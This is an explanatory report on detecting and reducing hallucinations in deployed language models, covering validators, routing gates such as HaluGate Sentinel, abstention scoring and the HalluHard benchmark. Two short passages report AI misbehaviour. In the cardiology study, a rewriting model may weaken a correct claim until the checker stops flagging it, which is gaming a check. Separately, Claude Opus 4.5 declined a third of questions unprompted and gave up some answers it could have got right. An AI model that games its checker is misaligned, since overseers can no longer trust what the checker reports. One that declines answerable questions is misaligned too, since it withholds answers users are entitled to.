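Suppose that, of ten equally weighted samples, seven contradict a sentence, two neither support nor contradict it, and one supports it. The sentence scores (7 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.7 for contradictions, the system would label the sentence contradicted.

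In one example, a model's short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said that he received his doctorate from Berkeley. The samples indicated Brandeis University, and Finch-Zk corrected that sentence and accepted the other ten. The final revision also added new material, including a degree date and several awards, and such additions can introduce new errors.

Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers that people had marked for errors. Finch-Zk scored an F1 of 0.651 for whole answers. SelfCheckGPT, which compares samples from a single model, scored 0.620, and a GPT-4 judge with retrieved documents scored 0.569.

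They tested correction on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-diamond. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 68.2% to 76.8%. Claude's gain depended on using other models and enough samples. Its accuracy stayed at 71.7% when all the samples came from Claude itself, and fell to 69.7% when there were only three samples. With ten samples, detection and correction together cost about 40 times as much as the original answer.

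The paper's larger gains are less convincing. A judge model rated 90.9% of Llama's corrected responses as fully accurate, up from 42.9%. But only 76.8% of those responses gave the right option, so the judge must have rated at least 14% of them fully accurate despite a wrong final answer. In a separate test on 50 search questions, people preferred the corrected answer 84% of the time, but the corrected answers were about 50% longer, which may have influenced the preference.

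Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a document. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that models can share a misconception, in which case agreement makes a false claim look reliable.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A validator can also search for evidence itself. A long answer may combine dozens of facts, so the usual method splits it into single claims and checks each one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes four stages: split the answer, retrieve evidence for each claim, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts.

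The Eiffel Tower answer contains three claims, about the date, the height and the city. According to the same paper, a good claim must be checkable, must follow from the original sentence and must make sense alone. "It is 500 metres tall" makes sense alone only if "the Eiffel Tower" replaces "it". *TriQua* (2026) adds more detailed rules, instructing the splitting model to leave out advice, such as "You should verify this", and to keep any "not" within the claim's main statement. Otherwise "the drug does not interact with alcohol" could turn into a claim that it does.

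The validator then needs evidence for each claim. *SAGE* (2025) describes two well-known systems. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia pages, and SAFE uses Google Search. More searching does not always help. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE sends five queries per claim but reads only the short snippets on the results page. In one case, repetitive snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper's own checker sent one query, processed the top five results more carefully and got the right verdict.

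Checking every claim also becomes slow and expensive as answers get longer, which is why *ElementCheck* (2026) checks whole sentences instead.

Some systems replace the verdict with a score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim *c* in an answer to question *x* by

*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)]₊

where sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. If a document scores 0.8 for similarity to the question and 0.7 for similarity to the claim, and no other document does better, *R* is 0.56. The system removes claims below a threshold that it sets using labelled examples. But similarity is not the same as support. "Built in 1950" and "built in 1889" are both close in meaning to a document about the tower's construction, so the score may not separate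 them well.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tests the whole method on 160 cardiology questions, which GPT-5.4 answered from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with the five most similar passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that the passages contradicted, for up to three rounds. Over 1,920 runs, only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error that the checker still flagged.

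That figure leaves out errors that the checker accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and Masimov and colleagues estimate from her results that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. With about seven accepted claims per answer, that would be roughly one undetected error for every four answers.

### Warning the user or blocking the answer

When the validator flags an answer, the company has to decide what to do with it, and some actions depend on the validator's precision far more than others. A warning depends on it least, because a false alarm leaves the answer intact. HaluGate can put the warning in the reply itself or in a header, which is data sent with the reply that normally only software reads. An application can use the header to show its own notice, log the problem or send the answer for review.

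Warnings help only if users act on them sensibly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier user studies. In one, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because the scores could not separate right from wrong answers at the same level of confidence. In another, showing sources and inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. A warning that shows "1950" beside "1887–1889" may therefore work better than a percentage. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that users may assume unhighlighted text has passed a check.

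Blocking requires much higher precision, because each false alarm on a correct answer withholds that answer from the user. False alarms are also more likely in longer answers. Suppose a validator wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, its mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to block an answer. It would block 2% of correct answers with one claim, but 33% of correct answers with 20 claims. HaluGate's severity scores let an application block contradictions and only warn about unverifiable spans.

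As with abstention, the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is unsupported, and suppose that missing an unsupported claim costs *λ* times as much as a false alarm. Passing the claim has an expected cost of *pλ*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *λ*)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.09. HaluGate's default of 0.8 makes sense if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, assuming the detector's scores are accurate probabilities.

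vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal, gives a different formula, which multiplies *λ* by (1 − *π*) ÷ *π*, where *π* is the share of cases that contain a hallucination. This lowers the threshold as hallucinations become rarer, so the validator would flag more claims when fewer are wrong. If *p* already reflects how common hallucinations are, the formula does not need *π* at all.

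A system can also stop an answer before the model finishes it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a probe that scores each token for hallucination risk as the model writes. If any score passes a threshold, the system stops and replies "I don't know". One false alarm again discards the whole answer, and the method does not work with closed models.

### Rewriting the answer

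Correcting the flagged claims preserves more of the answer than blocking it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compare three ways of correcting such claims. In one example, a model writes that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source, a news article, supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the date.

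| Method | Result in the example | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Claim unchanged | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | Nothing remains | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it | "She could face 15 years in prison." | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The percentages cover 916 answers that a first detector had flagged, and the last column gives Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts. Two other judge models ranked the methods in the same order, but the absolute percentages are unreliable. Before any repair, Llama flagged hallucinations in 78.4% of the answers that people had marked as clean. This measure also favors deletion, because a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be wrong.

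Only 40% of the claims that the second-stage checker flagged were unsupported according to the human labels. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers that reached the checker. But the first-stage detector prevented most unnecessary edits by letting most clean answers through unchecked, so the system edited only about 8% of all clean answers.

A false alarm does more harm when it triggers a rewrite than when it triggers a warning, because the rewriting model may replace a correct claim with a wrong one. In the cardiology study, a manual review found that only 45–51% of flags marked real errors, depending on how the system retrieved its evidence. The checker wrongly rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and 15 of them were wrong after rewriting. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. Masimov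 and colleagues explain that a mistaken flag leads the rewriting model to fix a problem that does not exist. The model may then change a correct figure, or weaken the claim until the checker no longer flags it.

More rounds of correction may not solve this. *KG-Guard* (2026), which checks answers drawn from a database of linked facts, returns its flags to the answering model for up to five rounds. Such a loop stops when the validator flags nothing more. If the validator is wrong about a claim, the loop can end with a false answer.

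### Trying another model or asking a person

The company can also discard the answer and send the question to another model, as a cascade does. In the cascade that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe, each model evaluates its own answer, but a validator with evidence could do this instead. A false alarm then leads to a second request, but the user may still get a correct answer, so the validator can be less precise if it triggers a retry than if it blocks the answer. Retrying helps only if the second model is more likely to be right. In the Eiffel Tower example, a better model could copy the dates from the tool result.

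*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing a remedy based on the likely cause, such as fetching new evidence when the old evidence is out of date. The system then checks the answer again and sends any remaining problems to another detection stage or to a person.

Human review can tolerate low precision, because a person can dismiss a false alarm before it changes the answer. But at the precision of the cardiology checker, reviewers would spend about half their time on claims that needed no correction. They would also miss any errors the checker didn't flag, unless the company used another method to find them.

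Masimov and colleagues tested one such method by using a second, stronger model to check 300 claims that the first had accepted. The second model disputed 11. The doctor found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 that both models had accepted. Eleven claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that reviewers should start with the claims that two models disagree on.

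## The case for relying on one model that abstains or searches

The model that writes the answer has more information than a router or validator. It has the whole conversation, any documents, and its own activations, which contain the signs of uncertainty that DRIFT's probe detects. A model that acts on this uncertainty can say "I don't know" or look the fact up before it makes a false claim.

Each added component can also fail. Suppose a gate recognises 90% of factual queries, and a validator that runs only on those queries finds 53% of the unsupported words, as vLLM's detector did. Together they find about 48%, even if every request comes with evidence. An improvement to the model itself applies to every request, including those a gate would mislabel.

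Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable in principle. A program could look up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would state no falsehoods, but few people would use it. The practical problem is getting a capable model to abstain on the right questions.

### Why models guess

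In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, recognising one. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. Any language model can classify these if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. The proof shows that

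err ≥ 2 × err_class − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_class is the share of statements it misclassifies. There are |*V*| possible valid statements and |*E*| possible wrong ones. The gap between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the cut-off is *δ*. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern reveals it. A classifier judging whether a given date is correct can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A model's error rate when it names a date is at least about twice the classifier's, so it will nearly always be wrong. (The term |*V*| ÷ |*E*| is only 1/364 here, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.) A related result implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should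 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capital of a country, which the text repeats many times.

Later stages of training aim to correct such errors, but right-or-wrong grading makes this harder. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

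Developers use accuracy scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, which favours guessing at each step. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

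### The confidence threshold

Under the penalty rule described earlier, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule with every score divided by 1 − *t*. A correct answer then earns 1 point, an abstention still scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

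Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Answer only the 60 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Right-or-wrong grading prefers the first policy, which makes ten times as many errors. With a penalty of 3, the second policy wins easily.

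Because the right penalty depends on the harm, the 2026 paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question, which it calls an open rubric. For example, the rule might give an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. An operator could put a similar instruction in a system prompt without retraining the model.

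### How well models judge their own uncertainty

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests open rubrics and a simple self-check on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. In the self-check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. The table shows results without an open rubric, before and after adding the self-check. The paper reports accuracy and accuracy minus errors, and the other shares are calculated from those two figures.

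| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The self-check removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model. For GPT-5, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from about 47% to 25%, so the self-check did much better than abstaining at random. But it triples the number of model calls and is in effect a validator built from the same model.

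Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being told to. When the prompt told it always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed correctly on about 27% of the questions it had declined, compared with 55% accuracy on those it had chosen to answer. So it was declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, though it also gave up a fair number of correct answers.

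The models are worse at meeting a stated threshold. An open rubric with a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the self-check, which is worse than declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the prompt made guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the given answers were right. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore expect more than one in ten of the answers given to be wrong.

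Later training may be part of the reason. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, GPT-4's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well.

Fan and colleagues find that models are also better at recognising some gaps in their knowledge than others. They asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and some about invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of a real artwork from a local gallery, and another asked which gallery represented an artwork that does not exist. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess seem worthwhile. Obscure items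 are the harder case for a company, since users probably ask about them more often than about invented ones.

### Training for abstention

The same scoring rule can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a correct one, the model gets the most reward on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If only correct answers are rewarded and wrong ones aren't penalized, it does best by never abstaining. Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

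Teaching a model the facts it lacks is not a simple substitute for having it abstain or search. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information could lower hallucination rates at first but raise them later.

A company that serves another developer's closed model cannot change the reward used to train it, but the company benefits when the developer does. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models from 2025 with the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3. One of the GPT-5 models, the "thinking" model, reasons at length before it answers, as o3 did.

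| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column helps show whether a model improved by saying less. The thinking model had a 65% lower share of wrong claims than o3 and gave only about 6% fewer correct claims. The main model had a 26% lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but gave 13% fewer correct claims, so caution may explain part of its improvement.

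In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which produced about 52% fewer hallucinations than its predecessor on critical medical, legal and financial requests, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*. In August, OpenAI announced another update to make answers "more reliable with facts" (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Operators who use such a model get these gains without running a router or validator.

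A more accurate model is not always better at abstaining, though. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate means that when it lacked the right answer, it usually guessed instead of abstaining.

### Searching on every factual question

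A model that abstains avoids giving a false answer, but the user still needs the right one. Search can often find it, especially for rare facts that models learn poorly in pretraining. If the model searches for every factual question, nobody has to predict which ones it would get wrong from memory.

Letting the model search works very well on well-documented subjects. On FActScore, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims failed without browsing and 1.0% failed with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Fan and colleagues report that the same model answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with search. There is little left to gain on that test, because about 3% of its reference answers may be wrong.

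A model that can search still needs to abstain, because some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Search also does little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts. For example, when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

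### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, published in February 2026, because older tests had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

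Each test is a conversation:

1. The model answers the opening question. The prompt tells it to cite a source for each factual claim.
2. Another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question.
3. The model answers again with the whole conversation in view. After a second follow-up, there are three answers.
4. A judge model takes five claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

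A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist as cited or does not fully support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that are hallucinated. In programming, where citations are rare, it is the share of responses that install, import or call something that does not exist.

Outside programming, claims are therefore judged strictly on whether they are supported. Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if any detail, such as the year, is wrong. A true statement with a slightly wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a hallucination rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false.

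### HalluHard's results

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search, at their default settings.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
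| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of any configuration with search on. The gains came mainly on research papers and medical guidelines. The rate was slightly higher with search for Opus on programming questions and for GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Each figure is based on about 600 responses or 1,500 claims, so increases this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

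Without search, stronger models hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest in its family, to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. In Anthropic's family, it fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus. Developers have released several newer models since, so current rates may be lower.

More reasoning helped less consistently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Longer reasoning tends to produce more detailed answers, which give the model more chances to hallucinate. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, at 76.8% compared with 75.8%.

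Hallucination rates also rose over the conversation in the three subjects that required citations. The model receives its earlier answers as part of each new request, so it can repeat a false reference. Of the 166 wrong references in GPT-5.2's first answers on research papers, 34 (20%) reappeared later. For most of the other models, the share was between 4% and 13%. In programming, rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. Models working alone did not reliably stop false references from spreading, but a validator could do so by removing them before the next turn.

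### Misread sources and the price of searching

Advocates of answer checking mainly object that a model can find the right source and still misreport it. For research questions, Fan and colleagues distinguish wrong references from claims that the cited source does not support.

| Model | Wrong references | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
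| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly solved the problem of wrong references for both models. But about half of GPT-5.2's claims were still unsupported.

The tools cause some of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have described papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Better access to full texts would help both models. Until then, a separate validator has an advantage only if it can open documents that the answering model could not.

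Searching for each statement also costs far more than searching once per question. When HalluHard's judge checked ten responses containing about 120 claims, the searches cost about $0.11, or roughly a cent per response. At that rate, a service that gave a million factual answers a day would pay about $11,000 a day for searches. Having the judge model read the results costs extra, and using OpenAI's built-in search agent for the same checks cost about three times as much in total.

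Supporters of routing can point to the same results. With search on, Opus had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking in three subjects, but about twice its rate in programming. A router that sent programming questions to GPT-5.2-thinking and everything else to Opus would have averaged 26.9%, compared with 30.2% for Opus alone. It would only have had to identify each question's subject, which is much easier than predicting whether a particular answer will be wrong.

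## Can a classifier recognise fact-seeking requests?

A classifier can easily label "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" as fact-seeking and "Write a poem about spring" as creative. Users also send fragments, pasted documents and requests that mix invention with fact, which can be harder to label.

### HaluGate Sentinel

HaluGate Sentinel, the gate in vLLM's router, estimates whether a prompt requires outside facts, not whether any answer is true, according to the project's model page (llm-semantic-router, *HaluGate Sentinel*).

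Sentinel uses ModernBERT, as HaluGate's detector does, with a final layer that gives each of the two labels a probability. The developers trained it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights *W* and learns a small correction, so that each adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* are narrow, so training changed only 3.4 million parameters, or 2.2% of the total. The training set had 50,000 prompts from 14 datasets, which vLLM lists as follows:

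| Label | Kind of prompt | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a check | Stand-alone questions | SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA |
| Needs a check | Questions in a dialogue | CoQA, FaithDial |
| Needs a check | Questions that tempt models into errors | TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FactCHD |
| Needs a check | Questions about a supplied document | A retrieval dataset from neural-bridge |
| Needs no check | Story ideas | WritingPrompts |
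| Needs no check | Code | CodeSearchNet |
| Needs no check | General instructions | Dolly, Alpaca (selected types only) |

The list on the model's own page omits Natural Questions, CodeSearchNet and the retrieval dataset, and adds NISQ, a collection of questions that supplies examples for both labels. According to the page, each label has 25,000 prompts.

Sentinel's reported accuracy on validation prompts is 96.4%, with an F1 of 0.965. It also labelled all 27 hand-picked borderline prompts correctly, but 27 is too few to show much. A classifier that got one in ten such prompts wrong would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

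### Why 96.4% may be too high

Apart from NISQ, the two halves of the training set come from different datasets, each with its own style. The trivia datasets consist of short questions, WritingPrompts consists of story ideas, and many Alpaca prompts are instructions that begin with a verb. A classifier could learn to recognise these styles and get most labels right without learning what makes a request factual. If the validation prompts come from the same datasets, style would predict their labels too. The model's page doesn't explain how the developers chose the validation prompts.

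Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured its effect on a similar task, detecting malicious requests. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, and many of them were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a simple classifier that used Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld one dataset at a time from training and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

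Using NISQ for both labels should help Sentinel, but it may not be enough. In Fomin's tests, accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

Shortcuts can be hard to remove because they may be spread throughout the text. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which nearly all the real articles named the news agency Reuters. Removing the agency's name, the topic labels and duplicate articles lowered a classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, and F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words. But on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims, the same kind of classifier had an AUROC close to chance. So did DistilBERT, a more capable language model that had scored 0.999 on the original collection.

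Sentinel probably generalises better than that, because a reader can learn a good deal about what a user wants from the wording of a request, but little about whether an article is true from its wording.

Nobody has published a test of Sentinel on a dataset left out of its training, or on real conversations. Liu and colleagues report the gate's speed but not its accuracy, and say that tests of HaluGate's detection accuracy are still in preparation. The 96.4% figure may not apply to the current default gate, because vLLM Semantic Router has since moved its default classifiers, including the one for facts, to a newer family of multilingual models.

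Another classifier from the same project, which assigns requests to 14 subjects such as law or chemistry, gives some idea of what to expect. It scored about 82% on exam questions that were also in its training data, and vLLM Semantic Router's bug report (2026) gives a score of 78.2% on 14,042 new exam questions. On a smaller set of queries written for the test, its accuracy was 74.5% for textbook phrasing, 65.8% for short fragments and 60.0% for casual phrasing. Sentinel should score higher because choosing between two labels is easier, but casual phrasing could lower its accuracy too.

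The best evidence from real conversations comes from a similar classifier. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) labelled 3,907 messages that people had sent to chatbots as information-seeking, content creation, coding, no request or not English, then trained ModernBERT on the labels. The average F1 for information-seeking messages was 0.91 with the large version and 0.89 with the base version, which Sentinel uses. So the task is feasible on real messages, though these scores are lower than Sentinel's 0.965. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the training and test messages came from the same four collections.

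### Hard cases

More training data will not fix an error in the labelling rule. The table shows how Sentinel's published rules apply to seven difficult requests, and does not report test results.

| Request | Label under the rules | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Debug this Python code" | No check | The code installs a package that does not exist |
| "Summarise this contract" | No check | The summary misstates a clause |
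| "Write a short biography of Leslie Lamport" | Unclear | Any sentence may contain a false detail |
| "Write a poem about Marie Curie" | Probably no check | A false date appears among invented images |
| "And her husband?" | Depends on the last message | The gate lacks the context |
| "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Check | The model accepts the false premise |
| "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" | Check, if the gate does not treat it as opinion | The advice rests on a false medical claim |

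vLLM gives a debugging request as an example that needs no check. But in HalluHard's coding tasks, even models with search often imported packages or called functions that do not exist. An operator could catch the invented packages without the classifier by looking up every package name in the programming language's public index.

Sentinel's examples of prompts that need no check include summarisation requests from Dolly. But a good summary depends on the facts in the supplied document, so these requests are factual queries in the sense used here, and a validator would have all the evidence it needs to check the answers. The sample code on Sentinel's page also keeps only the first 512 tokens of a prompt, so if a user pastes a long contract and puts the question at the end, the gate never receives the question.

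Biographies are full of checkable details, such as the wrong university that Finch-Zk found in its biography of Lamport. But a classifier trained on Ceron and colleagues' labels would probably not recognise a request for a biography as fact-seeking, because their instructions to labellers place "Writing a paragraph or summary on a topic" under content creation. A poem about Curie is harder to classify, since neither label suits the whole answer. Checking the poem could catch a wrong birthplace that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the validator may also flag metaphors as unsupported.

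A follow-up such as "And her husband?" could be about a physicist or a character in the user's novel, depending on the earlier messages. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) reports that 58.3% of 1,000 messages sampled from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2025 continued an earlier exchange. Sentinel's training data includes dialogue questions from CoQA, but its sample code classifies one message at a time. Ceron and colleagues let their human labellers read the earlier messages, but their classifier read only the current one. The obvious remedy is to give the gate the earlier messages too. Liu and colleagues' router already has this option for detecting attempts to bypass safety rules.

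Users' phrasing is also changing. In Šekrst and Karlić's samples, sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction rose from 8% of requests in 2023 to 17% in 2025. The study did not follow individuals, so part of the rise may come from new users. Either way, a gate trained on complete questions and instructions will receive more messages that are neither.

**False premises.** Sentinel would probably flag the Einstein question, because it looks like the questions in its training data. But the label does not indicate to the next model that the premise is wrong (Einstein's prize was for his work on the photoelectric effect). The gate is more likely to miss the same premise inside a writing task, such as "Write a toast to Einstein's Nobel Prize for relativity".

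**Advice.** A request for advice can sound like a request for an opinion, which Sentinel's rules exempt from checking. Of the 3,077 information-seeking queries in WildSEEK, 62% were "analytical", meaning they called for judgement, instructions, a comparison or a prediction. Many answers to such queries still rest on facts. When one user asked about retirement planning, the model suggested planning to live to 90–95 and lowering the annual withdrawal rate from the common 4% to 3–3.5%. A gate that recognised only questions with a single factual answer would miss figures like these.

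### How prevalence affects precision

The share of requests that are factual varies with the service and the definition. Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled 42% of messages as information-seeking in one collection and 74% in another. Šekrst and Karlić count 31% of requests in 2025 as information-seeking questions, a narrower category. vLLM puts the factual share in production at about 65%. The share would probably be far lower for a coding assistant.

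Suppose a gate is right on 96% of factual requests and 96% of the others. If *π* is the factual share, then

precision = 0.96*π* ÷ [0.96*π* + 0.04(1 − *π*)]

For 1,000 requests, this gives:

| Factual share | Factual requests flagged | Other requests flagged | Precision | Factual requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 624 | 14 | 98% | 26 |
| 42% | 403 | 23 | 95% | 17 |
| 10% | 96 | 36 | 73% | 4 |

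A classifier's precision depends on what share of a service's requests are fact-seeking. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of fact-seeking requests and 90% of other requests, its precision would be 94% on a service where 65% of requests are fact-seeking, but only 50% on one where 10% are.

Low precision matters less for a gate than for a validator that blocks answers. A false alarm sends a request that isn't fact-seeking to a slower or more expensive model, or triggers an unnecessary check. A missed factual request goes to the default model and skips the validator. The service with 65% factual requests has better precision, but it misses more than six times as many factual requests.

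The gate mislabels some requests, so the share it flags can differ from the true share of factual requests. When 10% of requests are factual, this gate flags 13.2%. An operator who knows the gate's error rates can calculate the true share as (flagged share − 0.04) ÷ 0.92, which here gives 10%.

### How to test a gate

A sound test would start with sources that were not in the classifier's training data. For Sentinel, this would mean training on 13 datasets and testing on the fourteenth, then repeating this for each dataset. Most of the datasets have only one label, so most tests would measure only one kind of error. Withholding TriviaQA would show how many unfamiliar factual questions the classifier misses, and withholding WritingPrompts would show how many story ideas it wrongly flags as fact-seeking.

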